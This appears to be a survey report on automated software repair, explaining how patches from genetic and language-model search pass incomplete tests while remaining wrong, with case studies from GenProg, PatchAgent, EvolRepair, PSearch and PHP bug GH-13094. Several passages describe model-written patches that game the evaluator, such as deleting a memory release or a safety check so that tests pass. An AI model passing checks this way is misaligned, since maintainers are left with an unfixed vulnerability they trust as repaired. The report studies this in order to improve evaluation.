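# Incomplete evaluators and overfitting in language-model search for software fixes

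## Searching for a fix, and what passing tests can show

Automated program repair uses software to fix bugs in other software. It produces a patch, a change to a program's source code, which programmers usually display as a few lines to remove and a few to add. Maintainers of large projects receive more bug reports than they have time to handle, which is the practical reason to have a machine write some of the patches.

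Many faults are only a nuisance, but a vulnerability is a fault that an attacker can exploit, for example to read private memory or run code on someone else's machine. A bad patch for a vulnerability is especially harmful because the maintainers believe they have fixed it and stop looking for a fix, while the attacker can still exploit it.

People judge patches mostly by testing. A test runs the program on one chosen input and compares the result with the expected result. A project's collection of tests is its test suite. The tests that existed before the fix are regression tests, which check whether the patch breaks existing behaviour. For a vulnerability, there may also be a proof-of-concept input (PoC) that triggers the flaw in the unpatched program, usually by crashing it.

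Repair tools that work from tests go through four steps, over and over:

1. Locate. The tool narrows down where the fault may be. One common method is to record which statements run during the failing test and to suspect those that no passing test reaches.
2. Propose. The tool writes a candidate, a changed version of the program. In recent systems a language model does this.
3. Run the checks. A program called the evaluator builds the candidate, runs the tests on it and returns a pass, a fail or a score.
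4. Keep or discard. The tool drops poor candidates and may build new ones from the better ones. It stops when a candidate passes everything or when time runs out.

### Plausible, correct and overfitted patches

Here is a five-line function in the language C, with a vulnerability in it.

```c
int get(const int *a, unsigned n, unsigned i) {
    if (i > n)
        return -1;
    return a[i];
}
```

The function receives an array `a` of `n` numbers and a position `i`. It should return the number at that position, or −1 if the array has no such position. Positions start at zero, so an array of three numbers has positions 0, 1 and 2. Position 3 does not exist, but it passes the check because 3 is not greater than 3. The function then returns whatever is in memory just after the array.

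Suppose the evaluator has two tests, both on an array holding 10, 20 and 30. The PoC test is `get(a, 3, 3)`, which must return −1 but currently does not. The regression test is `get(a, 3, 0)`, which must return 10 and already does.

The right patch changes the condition `i > n` to `i >= n`, but a patch that changes it to `i > 0` also passes both tests. In the PoC test, position 3 is greater than 0, so the function returns −1. In the regression test, position 0 is not greater than 0, so the function returns 10. However, `get(a, 3, 1)` now returns −1 instead of 20, and the caller can reach only the first element. The patch also leaves the flaw in place, because on an empty array, position 0 still gets past the check and the function reads memory outside the array.

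Both patches are plausible, meaning they pass all the evaluator's checks. Only `i >= n` is correct, because it removes the flaw and preserves the program's intended behaviour. The patch `i > 0` is overfitted, which means it is plausible but not correct. The term comes from statistics and machine learning, where a model overfits if it matches the data used to build it but does badly on new data.

The overfitted patch leaves the flaw in place and also destroys intended behaviour, but a patch can have either defect alone. The condition `n == 0 || i > 0` never lets the function read outside the array, but it still blocks access to the 20 and the 30. The condition `i > n || (n == 3 && i == 3)` gives the right answer for every valid position, but it prevents the out-of-bounds read only for arrays of length three. Both conditions pass both tests. Testers need more attacking inputs to catch a patch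 that leaves the flaw in place, and more ordinary inputs to catch one that destroys intended behaviour.

Researchers disagree about how strictly to define a correct patch. In *ComPass*, a system for predicting whether a patch is correct, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026) define a correct patch as one equivalent in meaning to the developer's intended fix. In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, a retrospective on their early repair tool GenProg, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) think that comparing a patch with the developer's own is probably too restrictive. They give the example of a GenProg patch for openldap, a directory server, that stops a denial-of-service attack by removing a faulty loop that checks very large request tags. Unlike the developer's version, the patched server can handle tags only up to 127, but openldap defines only 30 tags, so the two versions behave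 the same in practice. Under the definition used here, a correct patch removes the flaw and preserves intended behaviour, so a patch like this can be correct.

### Why a finite set of tests cannot settle the matter

If `n` and `i` each range from 0 to 7, the toy function has 64 possible pairs of inputs. For each pair, it must either return −1 or read the array. The two tests check two pairs and leave 62 unchecked, so 2^62 different behaviours, more than four quintillion, pass both tests, and only one of them is correct. Each further test on a new pair halves that number, but sixty more tests would still leave four behaviours, three of them wrong. Ruling out every wrong behaviour would take a test for every pair, and with ordinary 32-bit numbers there are 2^64 pairs.

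The same holds for any program with more possible inputs than tests. Le Goues and colleagues write in their retrospective that tests are a partial specification, and that one can always construct a program that passes them but fails the full specification.

This shows what is possible but gives little indication of how often a search goes wrong. Nearly all of those 2^62 behaviours are absurd, and no programmer would write them. How strongly a pass suggests that a fix is correct depends on which candidates the search tends to propose, which can only be found by experiment.

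### GenProg

*Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming* (Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues, 2009) described the method that became GenProg. Genetic programming imitates evolution by keeping a population of program variants, changing them at random, and breeding from those that score well. The input is a faulty program, at least one "negative" test that it fails, and a set of "positive" tests that it passes. The tool concentrates its changes on statements that run in the negative test but not in the positive ones. It deletes statements, swaps them, or inserts copies of statements from elsewhere in the program, on the theory that a program missing a check in one place often has a similar check in another. A variant's score is a weighted sum of the tests it passes. The search ends with the first variant that passes them all, and a final step removes changes that are not needed to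 pass the tests.

Weimer and colleagues recognized that a weak evaluator can accept a bad fix. Their example program computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers, but given 0 and 55, it prints the right answer and then loops forever. A variant that simply prints the second number and stops passes this negative test, but given 1071 and 1029, it prints 1029 instead of 21. One positive test with those numbers excludes this variant, so the search can go on to the proper repair, which adds a missing `exit` statement. They noted that several positive tests would be necessary in general.

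The method seemed to scale well. In *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (2012), Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues ran an improved GenProg on 105 defects from eight open-source C programs, which together had 5.1 million lines of code and 10,193 tests. They counted a patch as a repair if it passed the tests, and reported repairs for 55 defects at an average cost of $7.32 per successful repair.

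### What the patches did

Three years later, in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) reexamined the patches from GenProg and two similar tools: RSRepair, which searches at random, and AE, which is deterministic. They applied each patch, rebuilt the program, ran it on the inputs of the original test suite and compared the outputs with the correct ones. Then they examined by hand every patch that passed this check.

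| Tool | Patches examined | Plausible | Correct | Plausible patches equivalent to a single deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 | 104 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 | 37 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 22 |

Most of the patches did not even produce correct outputs on the test inputs, but a faulty evaluator passed them. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only whether the program had exited normally and did not check the image it produced. For the language PHP, the script that ran the tests was itself a PHP program, and the evaluator ran it with the patched version of PHP. A patch could therefore pass by crashing the script or making it exit early with a success code. Qi and colleagues call such a check a weak proxy, meaning that it tests for something that tends to accompany correct output instead of testing the output itself.

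Repairing the evaluator removes those patches and leaves the ones that matter more for the argument here. Of the 181 plausible patches in the table, 12 are correct, about 7 in 100. The five correct GenProg patches cover two of the 105 defects. These verdicts rest on more than opinion, since for each incorrect patch Qi and colleagues had a test that exposed it, and where they had to write a new one, the developers' version of the program passed it. (They also found that 36 of the 105 "defects" were deliberate changes of functionality with no bug behind them, which makes the benchmark an odd one.)

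The last column explains most of the failures. About 90% of the plausible patches amounted to deleting one statement or block, or inserting one `return` or `exit`. Typically only one test exercised the faulty feature, so removing the feature eliminated the failure without causing any other test to fail. One patched program could no longer perform standard tasks such as decompressing a non-empty file.

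In security code, a generated patch may pass the tests by removing a safety check. One version of libtiff had a badly written check for integer overflow, which occurs when the result of a calculation is too large for the space reserved for it. The test suite included a case where the check fired when it shouldn't, but none where it fired when it should. The generated patches removed the check, which reopened a vulnerability from an earlier version that let a remote attacker run arbitrary code.

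To find out how much the elaborate search contributed, Qi and colleagues built a much simpler tool called Kali. It can only force an `if` condition to be always true or always false, insert a `return`, or delete a statement. It tries these changes in a fixed order on the 500 most suspicious statements, testing fewer than 1,700 candidates per defect, and accepts a patch that gives correct outputs on the whole suite. On the same 105 defects, with the evaluator repaired, Kali found plausible patches for 27 and correct ones for three. GenProg had plausible patches for 18 and correct ones for two; AE had 27 and three. A tool that only removes code therefore did as well as tools meant to repair it, and counting plausible patches would not reveal the difference between them. Kali's patches were still useful because they often pointed to the line or function that the developers had changed.

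GenProg still failed to find correct patches when it was given better tests. Qi and colleagues reran it on the cases where it had produced incorrect patches, after repairing the evaluator and adding tests that exposed those patches. GenProg produced 13 new patches for two of the defects, all of them wrong, and with two more tests it produced none. A stricter evaluator can reject a wrong patch, but the tool must still be able to generate a correct one, and GenProg mostly could not. Another tool of the time could express correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, and only three of those patches were ones GenProg could generate. The scoring also gave the search little guidance, because most defects came with a single failing test, so a candidate either passed it or scored no better than the original program.

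GenProg's creators argue that a patch that deletes functionality is not always bad. In their retrospective, Le Goues and colleagues describe an experiment in which they automatically repaired a web server running a vulnerable version of PHP, then replayed 12,000 past PHP requests. A repair might close the vulnerability but disable the replacement of single characters in text. Even so, the share of requests whose answers differed by even one byte was statistically indistinguishable from zero. They argue that losing a rarely used feature may be acceptable when the vulnerability is severe and no human operator is available. That seems right, but the argument applies only to patches that remove the flaw while losing some functionality, so it does not justify the libtiff patches, which removed a protection.

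### Tests that the search never saw

Qi and colleagues judged patches one at a time, which is slow and needs experts. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, also from 2015, Smith, Barr and colleagues used a second test suite to judge them instead. They collected 998 faulty versions of six small C programs that students had submitted in an introductory course. Each assignment had two independent test suites. The instructor had written one from the assignment's requirements, and the researchers generated the other, mostly automatically, to exercise every branch of a model solution. They gave the repair tool one suite and kept the other as held-out tests, which are used only to judge the result of the search.

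When the instructor's tests guided the search, the median GenProg patch passed all of them, as it had to, and 75.0% of the held-out tests (the mean was 68.7%). RSRepair, which Smith and colleagues call by its earlier name TrpAutoRepair, had the same median and a mean of 72.1%. These percentages aren't comparable to Qi's 7 in 100, because they measure the share of held-out tests that a patch passes. A patch that fails a quarter of those tests is wrong, and one that passes them all may still be wrong in behavior that neither suite tests.

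When Smith and colleagues gave the tools only a quarter or half of the guiding tests, the patches did worse on the held-out ones. Patches made using the automatically generated suite did much worse on the instructor's tests than patches made using the instructor's tests did on the generated suite. On programs that already passed most of their tests, the tools were about as likely to break held-out tests as to fix them. This last result should worry anyone patching a vulnerability, because a mature program with one vulnerability also passes most of its tests. However, the programs in the study were student exercises of 13 to 24 lines, far smaller than a web server.

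One of their cases shows the same mechanism as the toy function. A student's program for finding the median of three numbers failed one of the six generated tests and one of the instructor's seven. GenProg, working from the generated tests, produced a patch that returns the third number whenever the second is smaller than the first. Only one of the six tests has a second number smaller than the first. Its input is 2, 0, 1, where the third number happens to be the median, and the patched program passes all six tests. But given 6, 2 and 8, it returns 8 instead of 6, and it fails two of the instructor's tests, one more than the student's version did.

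The students had worked under conditions similar to the tools'. They could submit as often as they liked, and each time they learned only how many of the instructor's tests their program passed. Their final versions also overfitted, and the difference from the tools was not statistically significant, so random mutation is not the only cause of overfitting. Trimming GenProg's patches to a minimum did not reduce overfitting, and letting several patches for the same program vote on each answer helped very little.

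All these tools predate the use of language models for repair. GenProg could only delete code or copy code already in the program, whereas a language model can write the missing check from scratch. The error rates of 2015 therefore do not carry over to present systems, whose rates researchers have measured separately. A 2025 study also asked Smith's question about language models. The evaluator has changed less. Le Goues and colleagues observe that tests are still the de facto standard for guiding and judging repairs, both in machine-learning work and in their own.

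## Setting up the search: proposing, scoring and selecting candidates

GenProg changed code at random. A language model can take in the bug report and the surrounding code before it writes a change, so more of its candidates make sense, but the loop around the model is much the same as in 2009:

```
pool = [the faulty program and its test results]
repeat until the budget runs out:
    parents   = choose(pool)
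    prompt    = build_prompt(bug report, parents, their test results)
    candidate = apply(model(prompt), parents)
    result    = evaluate(candidate)
    add candidate and result to pool
    if candidate passed every check: return candidate
    pool      = select(pool)
return nothing
```

`choose` picks one or more earlier versions to work from, starting with the faulty program. `build_prompt` turns them into a prompt for the model, which replies with edits or a whole new file. `evaluate` runs the evaluator, and `select` decides which candidates to keep as possible parents. The budget may be a number of attempts, a sum of money or a time limit. The loop stops at the first plausible patch, and no step tests whether that patch is correct.

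Small choices in the prompt can change the outcome substantially. In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) told a coding agent how to build and test the project it was repairing. For C and C++ programs, this raised by about 20% the rate at which patches stopped the PoC from crashing the program. The gain was much smaller for Go and Rust, where projects build in a uniform way, so the agent can work out the commands itself.

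### AlphaEvolve

Google introduced AlphaEvolve, the best-known general version of this loop, in 2025. People mostly use it to look for better algorithms and mathematical constructions, but a repair search needs the same parts. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes them as a population of programs, a language model that "mutates" some of the better ones, and an evaluator, usually written by the user, that scores the results.

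*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies AlphaEvolve to computation on encrypted data and describes the steps of the search. The user writes instructions, a starting program and the evaluator. AlphaEvolve then samples programs from its database and prompts from a pool, and sends them to language models, which return modified code. It compiles, scores and ranks the new code, and adds only the top-ranked correct programs to the database.

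If the database kept only the highest scorers, it would soon fill up with near copies of one program. AlphaEvolve uses two methods to prevent this. It evolves several populations, called islands, separately. It also uses MAP-Elites, which sorts programs into boxes by a feature such as length or complexity and keeps the best program in each box.

Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* divides the evaluator into three gates. Validation checks that the code compiles and is safe to run. Verification runs the tests. Evaluation measures whatever the user wants to improve, such as speed, and a repair search can usually omit this gate. The evaluator then returns one overall score for AlphaEvolve to maximize, the separate scores behind it, and text logs that go into later prompts. But Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* describes the logs of failed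 validations as useful for later analysis, not as a search signal. A user who wants the model to learn from compiler errors would need to check which description is correct.

Writing the evaluator is most of the user's work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months discovering constraints they had not stated and finding rewards that led the search to valid solutions. A maintainer who wants a fix faces the same problem, because a requirement that the evaluator does not check does not affect which candidates the search keeps.

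### What one attempt passes to the next

Search designs differ most in how much of the earlier attempts the model gets to see.

| Design | What the next prompt contains from earlier attempts |
|---|---|
| Independent sampling | Nothing |
| Revising one candidate | The latest candidate and its test output |
| Evolving a population | Several candidates and their test results |

Independent samples can run in parallel, and a bad idea in one cannot spread to the others. Revision takes the test output into account, but it can use up the whole budget on one bad idea. A population preserves alternatives, but it requires longer prompts and a more complex search procedure.

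Al-Maamari (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail*, measured how well a language model repairs vulnerabilities in independent attempts. The study used 64 Java vulnerabilities from the Vul4J benchmark, which has at least one exploit test for each. The prompt contained the vulnerable code and the type of weakness, and asked for corrected code. The model made five attempts per vulnerability without feedback, and one attempt timed out, leaving 319 patches. Of these, 79 (24.8%) compiled, stopped the exploit and passed the project's test suite. Al-Maamari calls these patches correct, but under this report's definitions they are plausible. Another 33 passed the test suite but left the program exploitable, so an evaluator without the exploit test would have accepted them.

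The success rate depended heavily on the type of flaw. 18 of 40 patches for infinite loops succeeded, but none of the 40 for faulty input validation did, probably because the model would have to know which inputs each application should accept.

The paper identifies its model as Gemini 2.0 Flash in the introduction but as Gemini 3.0 Flash in the description of the experiment. Google released the first around the start of 2025 and the second at the end of that year. Either way, the 24.8% came from a small, fast model that is no longer current.

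Newer studies often count differently, which makes the figure hard to update. *Not Just Any Example* (2026) tests OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and several open models on 291 C and C++ repair targets. It draws three candidates and counts a success if any of them passes. Better models also don't necessarily produce better fixes. Le and colleagues found that newer models did only marginally better on developer tests, the tests that maintainers had added with their own fixes.

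### Revising one candidate: PatchAgent

*Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) uses a very simple form of revision. The conversation with the model starts with the source files and descriptions of the vulnerability and the PoC. If the patch fails, the program adds it and the evaluator's feedback to the conversation and prompts the model for a revised version.

In *PATCHAGENT*, Yu, Guo and colleagues built PatchAgent for C and C++ programs. It gives the model more to do by using it as an agent, which means the model chooses the next action itself. The model can view a range of lines, look up where the program defines a name, or submit a patch for validation. So one system locates the fault, writes the patch and tests it.

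Their example comes from wasm3, an interpreter for WebAssembly programs. A function called `GetOpInfo` looks up an instruction in a table and returns a pointer to the entry without checking that the instruction's number lies within the table. The crash comes later, when another function, `Compile_BlockStat`, uses the pointer. The crash report lists `Compile_BlockStat` but not `GetOpInfo`, which had already returned. An agent with only the basic actions looked at a few lines around the crash and added a check there. The patch failed validation, and so did similar ones on later runs. A human expert traced the pointer back to `GetOpInfo` and put the check in the right place.

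PatchAgent adds four aids to make the agent behave more like the expert. It rewrites the crash report in clearer terms, follows chains of definitions automatically, corrects wrong line numbers in the model's requests and patches, and shows the model a sample of its failed patches and tells it not to write similar ones.

The failed patches matter because the model tends to repeat itself. In one case, a program crashed when it tried to copy text that was missing. The model kept proposing to store a null pointer, which marks a missing value, in place of the copy. But other parts of the program measure the length of the stored text and would crash on a null pointer. The correct patch stores an empty string.

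A patch passes PatchAgent's evaluator if it compiles, stops the PoC from triggering the flaw and passes the functional tests. Yu and colleagues also added a check for memory leaks. When the flaw was that a program used memory after releasing it, the model sometimes "fixed" it by deleting the release, which stopped the crash but leaked the memory.

### Partial credit

An evaluator can return pass or fail, or the share of tests that a candidate passes. With pass or fail, all failed candidates get the same score, so the search has no reason to build on one over another. Google Cloud therefore recommends giving a program that passes four of five tests a score of 0.8. Code that fails validation should get a large penalty, such as −10,000, so that AlphaEvolve ignores it.

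Partial credit assumes that a candidate passing more tests is closer to a correct fix. Le and Van (2026), in *Semantic Evolution over Populations for LLM-Guided Automated Program Repair*, give an example where this is false. The program has to find a number in a rotated sorted list, a sorted list whose front part has moved to the end, such as 4, 5, 6, 7, 0, 1, 2. If the first element is no larger than the middle one, the program treats the left half as sorted, checks whether the target lies between that half's end values, and discards the half that cannot contain the target.

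This works if no number occurs twice. But if the program searches for 0 in 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, the first and middle elements are both 1, so it treats the left half as sorted, rules out 0 there, and discards the half that contains it.

The example has six tests, two of them with repeated numbers. The faulty program passes five, for a score of 0.83. (Le and Van list both tests with repeated numbers as failures, but the program they print does find the 3 in 1, 1, 1, 3, 1.) A score that high makes a small adjustment look like the obvious next step, and Le and Van report that two earlier systems, REx and ChatRepair, got stuck adjusting comparisons. The correct fix drops the assumption that one half is always recognizably in order. When the first, middle and last elements are equal, the program removes both ends and searches again.

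An incorrect candidate can even get the maximum score. Suppose the program drops the last element once, before it starts searching, if that element equals the first. This version passes all six tests, but it still fails to find the 0 in the list 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1.

Partial credit has a different weakness for vulnerabilities, where it can rank a promising candidate below the unpatched program. Suppose a project has 200 regression tests and one PoC. The unpatched program already scores 200 out of 201. A candidate that is on the right track but breaks two tests and does not yet stop the PoC scores only 198.

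Al-Maamari's scoring has the same weakness. He gave half the marks for stopping the exploit and half for the share of functional tests passed, so a patch that changes nothing would earn about 0.5. The average patch earned 0.542. Because only one patch came close to full marks without reaching them, he concluded that iterating on failed patches is unlikely to help, though he did not try it. The lack of near misses doesn't support that conclusion, because an exploit test either passes or fails and this score could hardly have shown one.

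### EvolRepair and PSearch

Le and Van's own system, EvolRepair, is built for cases like the rotated list. It records which tests each candidate passes as well as how many. If one candidate passes tests 1, 2 and 3 out of five and another passes tests 1, 2 and 4, both score 0.6, but they have repaired different things. EvolRepair measures their similarity by dividing the number of tests that both pass by the number that at least one passes, here 2/4, or 0.5. It groups similar candidates, and also forms mixed groups with members from several of the similarity groups.

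EvolRepair creates new candidates by recombination and mutation. In recombination, the model receives a whole group of candidates with their test results and writes one program that combines the best parts. In mutation, it receives one candidate and a report of how it failed, then revises the candidate. EvolRepair then removes duplicates and keeps the candidates with the highest pass rates. Because this selection still uses ordinary partial credit, it can drop a candidate with the right idea but a low score before the search builds on it.

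PSearch, which Hu and Sun (2026), in *PSEARCH*, describe, deals with the shortage of informative tests. It arranges patches in a tree with the faulty program at the root. Each patch is a child of the one it revises, and a patch that fails stays in the tree as a partial solution. To choose which patch to revise next, PSearch starts at the root and moves repeatedly to the child with the highest value of

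average reward + 0.7 × √(2 ln *P* / *N*)

where *P* is the number of times the search has visited the parent and *N* the number of times it has visited the child. The second term favours patches that the search has seldom tried. Say the parent has had ten visits. A child with an average reward of 0.6 after six visits comes to 1.21, and a child with 0.4 after two visits comes to 1.46, so PSearch goes to the weaker but less explored one. After scoring a new patch, it also updates the values of the patches above it, which means that a patch gains or loses by what its revisions achieve.

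PSearch uses the pass rate as the reward if a bug has more than about ten tests. Many bugs have only one test that exposes them. For these, PSearch asks the language model to rate each patch from 0 to 100, averages five ratings, and gives negative rewards to patches that don't compile or that repeat earlier errors. The ratings guide the search where the tests can't, but they are the model's judgments of its own patches. A patch must still pass every test to count as plausible.

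### What the repair systems achieved

| System | Benchmark | Budget per bug | Result | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchAgent | 178 C and C++ vulnerabilities | 15 iterations with each of five models from 2024 | 164 with all models together, 151 with the best one | PoC no longer triggers the flaw, functional tests pass |
| EvolRepair | 326 faulty Python programs for 120 contest problems | About 41 attempts | 96.6% with DeepSeek V3.1, 43.3% with Llama 3.3 | Whole test suite passes |
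| PSearch | 835 Java bugs from Defects4J | 32 patches with GPT-3.5 | 201 | Tests pass, and a manual check finds the patch equivalent to the developer's |
| PSearch | 300 GitHub issues from SWE-bench Lite | 16 patches with Qwen3-Coder-480B | 164 | The benchmark's tests pass |

The results are not comparable with each other, partly because they count different things, as the last column shows. Yu and colleagues' 164 for PatchAgent and Le and Van's percentages for EvolRepair count plausible patches. Hu and Sun's 201 for PSearch on Defects4J counts only the bugs whose patches they accepted after inspection. PSearch found plausible patches for 280 bugs, so 28% of those were not fixed by their standard.

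EvolRepair's evaluator also used the same tests to guide the search and to judge its result. Le and Van acknowledge that a test suite may be incomplete and lead to overfitting. Language models wrote the faulty programs, and Le and Van kept only those that already passed some of their tests. On SWE-bench Lite, Hu and Sun gave PSearch the benchmark's own tests and the exact location of each fault, neither of which a maintainer with a new bug report would have. With GPT-3.5, PSearch repaired 27 of the 79 vulnerabilities in Vul4J, and ChatRepair repaired 15.

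PatchAgent worked under more realistic conditions, because it received only the code, the crash report and the tests. Yu and colleagues also tried it on ten vulnerabilities from 2024, too recent to be in the model's training data, to check whether its repairs depended on having seen published fixes. It repaired eight. In the main experiment, it produced 33,336 incorrect patches. About 45% of these had syntax errors, 49% failed the security test and 6% failed only the functional tests. An evaluator that ran only the PoC would have accepted that last group, some 1,900 patches. Running the checks took roughly three quarters or more of the total time, so a faster test suite would speed up this search more than a faster model would.

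### Whether the machinery is worth it

A search can do well because its design is good, or because it makes many attempts with a capable model. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tried to separate these explanations by comparing elaborate systems with two very simple ones. The first draws independent samples and keeps the best. The second, sequential conditioned sampling, generates a batch of programs, shows the model a few of those that ran without errors, picked at random regardless of score, and asks for another batch.

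Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, on four of nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve work, with a budget of $20 per problem. Sequential sampling did so on six. Independent sampling also matched or beat the specialized system AIDE in three of ten machine-learning competitions with a 24-hour limit, and sequential sampling did so in six. Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per mathematical problem, so the exact counts for those problems may be partly due to chance.

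The formulation of a problem mattered more than the search method. Reformulating one of the mathematical problems let every method improve on the old best bound of 0.3521 and reach 0.3482. AlphaEvolve had previously improved that bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521.

The remaining task was to design scaffolds for competition mathematics questions. A scaffold is a program that determines how to query a language model and combine its answers. Independent sampling did as well as ShinkaEvolve, but neither beat a handwritten scaffold that gives the model the same question several times and takes the most common answer. The searches had scored each scaffold on only about 100 answers, and the model's answers vary from run to run, so the winning scaffolds were selected partly by luck. Their accuracy fell by more than 10% on new questions, compared with about 5% for the handwritten scaffold. Noise in an evaluator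 can thus be enough to cause overfitting. Retesting the promising candidates on a larger set helped. Some program flaws also appear only on some runs, so Le and colleagues run each PoC ten times before accepting that a patch has stopped it.

None of these tasks was software repair, so the result does not show that simple sampling would match EvolRepair or PSearch, but it does make their comparisons look weak. Le and Van gave EvolRepair and its rivals about 41 attempts each and compared them with a single unaided attempt. With DeepSeek V3.1, one attempt solved 82.5% of the programs and three independent attempts solved 85.5%, but there is no figure for 41 independent attempts. EvolRepair's lead over REx on that model is about seven programs out of 326. Grouping candidates by the tests they pass, instead of by score, accounts for about two programs. Removing mutation, which simply revises candidates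 using test output, had a much larger effect, lowering success from 96.6% to 88.1%.

Hu and Sun came closer to a fair test. With GPT-3.5 and 16 patches per bug, PSearch correctly fixed 159 Defects4J bugs, while independent sampling fixed 132. Asking the model to reason before answering raised independent sampling to 139, so better prompting explains seven of the 27 extra fixes. The other 20 came from the search and its scoring. However, PSearch also used model calls to reflect and to rate patches, so the two methods had different budgets despite producing the same number of patches. Anyone setting up a repair search can run an equal-budget comparison by spending the same money on independent samples and using the same evaluator.

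## Choosing the checks, and how a wrong fix passes each one

Whoever sets up a repair search has to decide what its evaluator will run. For vulnerabilities there are four usual checks, which Le and colleagues apply in this order:

1. Build the patched program.
2. Run the PoC.
3. Run the regression tests.
4. Add the developer test and run the tests again.

They count a bug as fully resolved only if the patch passes all four. A maintainer with a new bug report normally has only the first three, because developer tests arrive with the developers' fix, which does not exist yet.

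### The build

Building the patched code checks that it compiles. This removes many bad candidates (nearly half of PatchAgent's failed patches had syntax errors), but it doesn't test what the program does. A patch that only adds a comment will build, and so will every wrong version of the `get` function from the first example.

The way the evaluator builds the program also affects the later checks. A read just past the end of an array often causes no crash. The program continues with a stray value, so the PoC appears harmless even before the bug is fixed. Testers therefore often build C and C++ programs with AddressSanitizer, a tool that adds checks to memory accesses and stops the program with a report when one goes outside the memory the program has reserved. The version users receive normally lacks these checks, and the compiler has usually optimized it more heavily. A patch can therefore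 work in one build and fail in the other, as an example from LLVM below shows.

### The proof-of-concept input

Running the PoC shows whether one known attack still works. Many correct fixes make the program refuse the malicious input and exit with an error code, so an evaluator that treated every error code as a failure would reject them. Le and colleagues wrote their PoC scripts to report a failure only when the program crashes in the way associated with the vulnerability.

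Some vulnerabilities never cause a crash. *VulnRepairEval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collects working exploits for 23 vulnerabilities in Python projects and checks whether each exploit still has its expected effect after a patch. It runs the exploit in two isolated environments that differ only in the patch. If the exploit succeeds in the unpatched environment and fails in the patched one, the patch must be the reason. Without the unpatched run, a failure caused by a missing library would look like a successful repair.

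The patch may still have stopped the exploit without properly fixing the bug. It may check for the PoC and reject only that input, as the condition `n == 3 && i == 3` does in the toy function. It may also disable the feature that the exploit uses or, in the extreme case, stop the library from loading, which blocks every exploit. Wang and colleagues count a repair as successful when the original exploit stops working, and both kinds of patch would meet that standard. Regression tests catch a disabled feature if one of them uses it, but they can't catch a patch that rejects only the PoC, because it leaves all other behaviour unchanged.

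### Regression tests

Regression tests protect existing behaviour, but running more of them does not check how a patched program handles the inputs that trigger the flaw. The unpatched program passes its regression tests, so none of them can contain an input that reliably makes it crash. For flaw-triggering inputs, the evaluator has only the PoC check, which requires only that the program not crash. A patched program therefore passes whether it responds to such an input with the right answer, a wrong answer or an error message.

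Bug GH-13094 in the programming language PHP falls into this gap. PHP's `range` function lists the values between two endpoints, so `range(1, 4)` gives 1, 2, 3 and 4, and `range('a', 'd')` gives the letters from a to d. According to the PHP Manual's *range* page, the result is a sequence of floats (numbers that can have a fractional part) if at least one endpoint is a float. The call `range(9.9, '0')` should therefore count down from 9.9 in steps of one, even though its second endpoint is a string (a piece of text). Instead, it crashed PHP with a segmentation fault, which occurs when a program tries to use memory that the operating system has not given it. The changelog for PHP 8.3.3, which Linux Compatible reproduces, lists the fix as "range(9.9, '0') causes segmentation fault".

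Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair*, used this bug to introduce PVBench, a collection of 209 vulnerabilities that come with developer tests. (Some of them had also built PatchAgent.) In simplified form, the faulty code works like this:

```c
if (start_type >= STRING || end_type >= STRING) {
    if (start_type + end_type < 2 * STRING)
        goto numbers;
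    low  = first_byte(start);
    high = first_byte(end);
    /* list the characters from low to high */
}
```

PHP gives each type a numeric tag. Integers have tag 4, floats 5, strings 6 and arrays 7. The outer condition holds if at least one endpoint has a tag of 6 or more. The inner condition should then send mixed pairs to the branch for numbers and pairs of strings to the branch for characters. The tags of two strings add up to 12, and those of a string and a number add up to less, so the programmer tested whether the sum was below 12.

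In GH-13094 the tags are 5 and 7. Their sum is 12, so the program does not jump to the branch for numbers and instead reads the first byte of each endpoint as if both were strings. The first endpoint is the float 9.9, and the program treats the bits that encode it as the memory address of a string. That address is not readable, so PHP crashes.

The 7 needs an explanation, since `'0'` is a string and should have tag 6. Yu and colleagues describe the second argument as an array, and Le and colleagues give the crashing call as `range(9.9, [])`, where `[]` is an empty array. But the PHP Manual states that `range` has rejected arrays with a type error since version 8.3.0, and the title in the changelog has no array in it. A redesign of the function for PHP 8.3 suggests a likelier reason. Banyard (2023), in *Define proper semantics for range() function*, proposed that a one-digit string should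 count as a character when the other endpoint is a letter, so that `range('9', 'A')` lists characters. Next to a number, the same digit still counts as a number. The code needs some way to mark a string that can be either, and it seems to borrow tag 7 for this purpose. The old condition then gives these results:

| Endpoints | Example | Sum of tags | Branch taken | Right branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
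| Integer and letter | `range(5, 'z')` | 10 | Numbers | Numbers |
| Integer and digit string | `range(5, '0')` | 11 | Numbers | Numbers |
| Float and letter | `range(9.9, 'z')` | 11 | Numbers | Numbers |
| Float and digit string | `range(9.9, '0')` | 12 | Characters | Numbers |
| Two letters | `range('a', 'z')` | 12 | Characters | Characters |
| Digit string and letter | `range('9', 'A')` | 13 | Characters | Characters |

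Only one kind of pair in the table goes wrong, which helps explain how the bug escaped notice. The table also shows how regression tests can catch a fix that corrects this pair but breaks another. Suppose a candidate changes `<` to `<=`. The float and the digit string would then go to the right branch, but two letters would go to the branch for numbers. `range('a', 'z')` would no longer list the alphabet, and any regression test that lists letters would fail.

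The developers replaced the sum with a direct comparison. Their condition is `start_type < STRING || end_type < STRING`, so any pair that includes a number goes to the branch for numbers.

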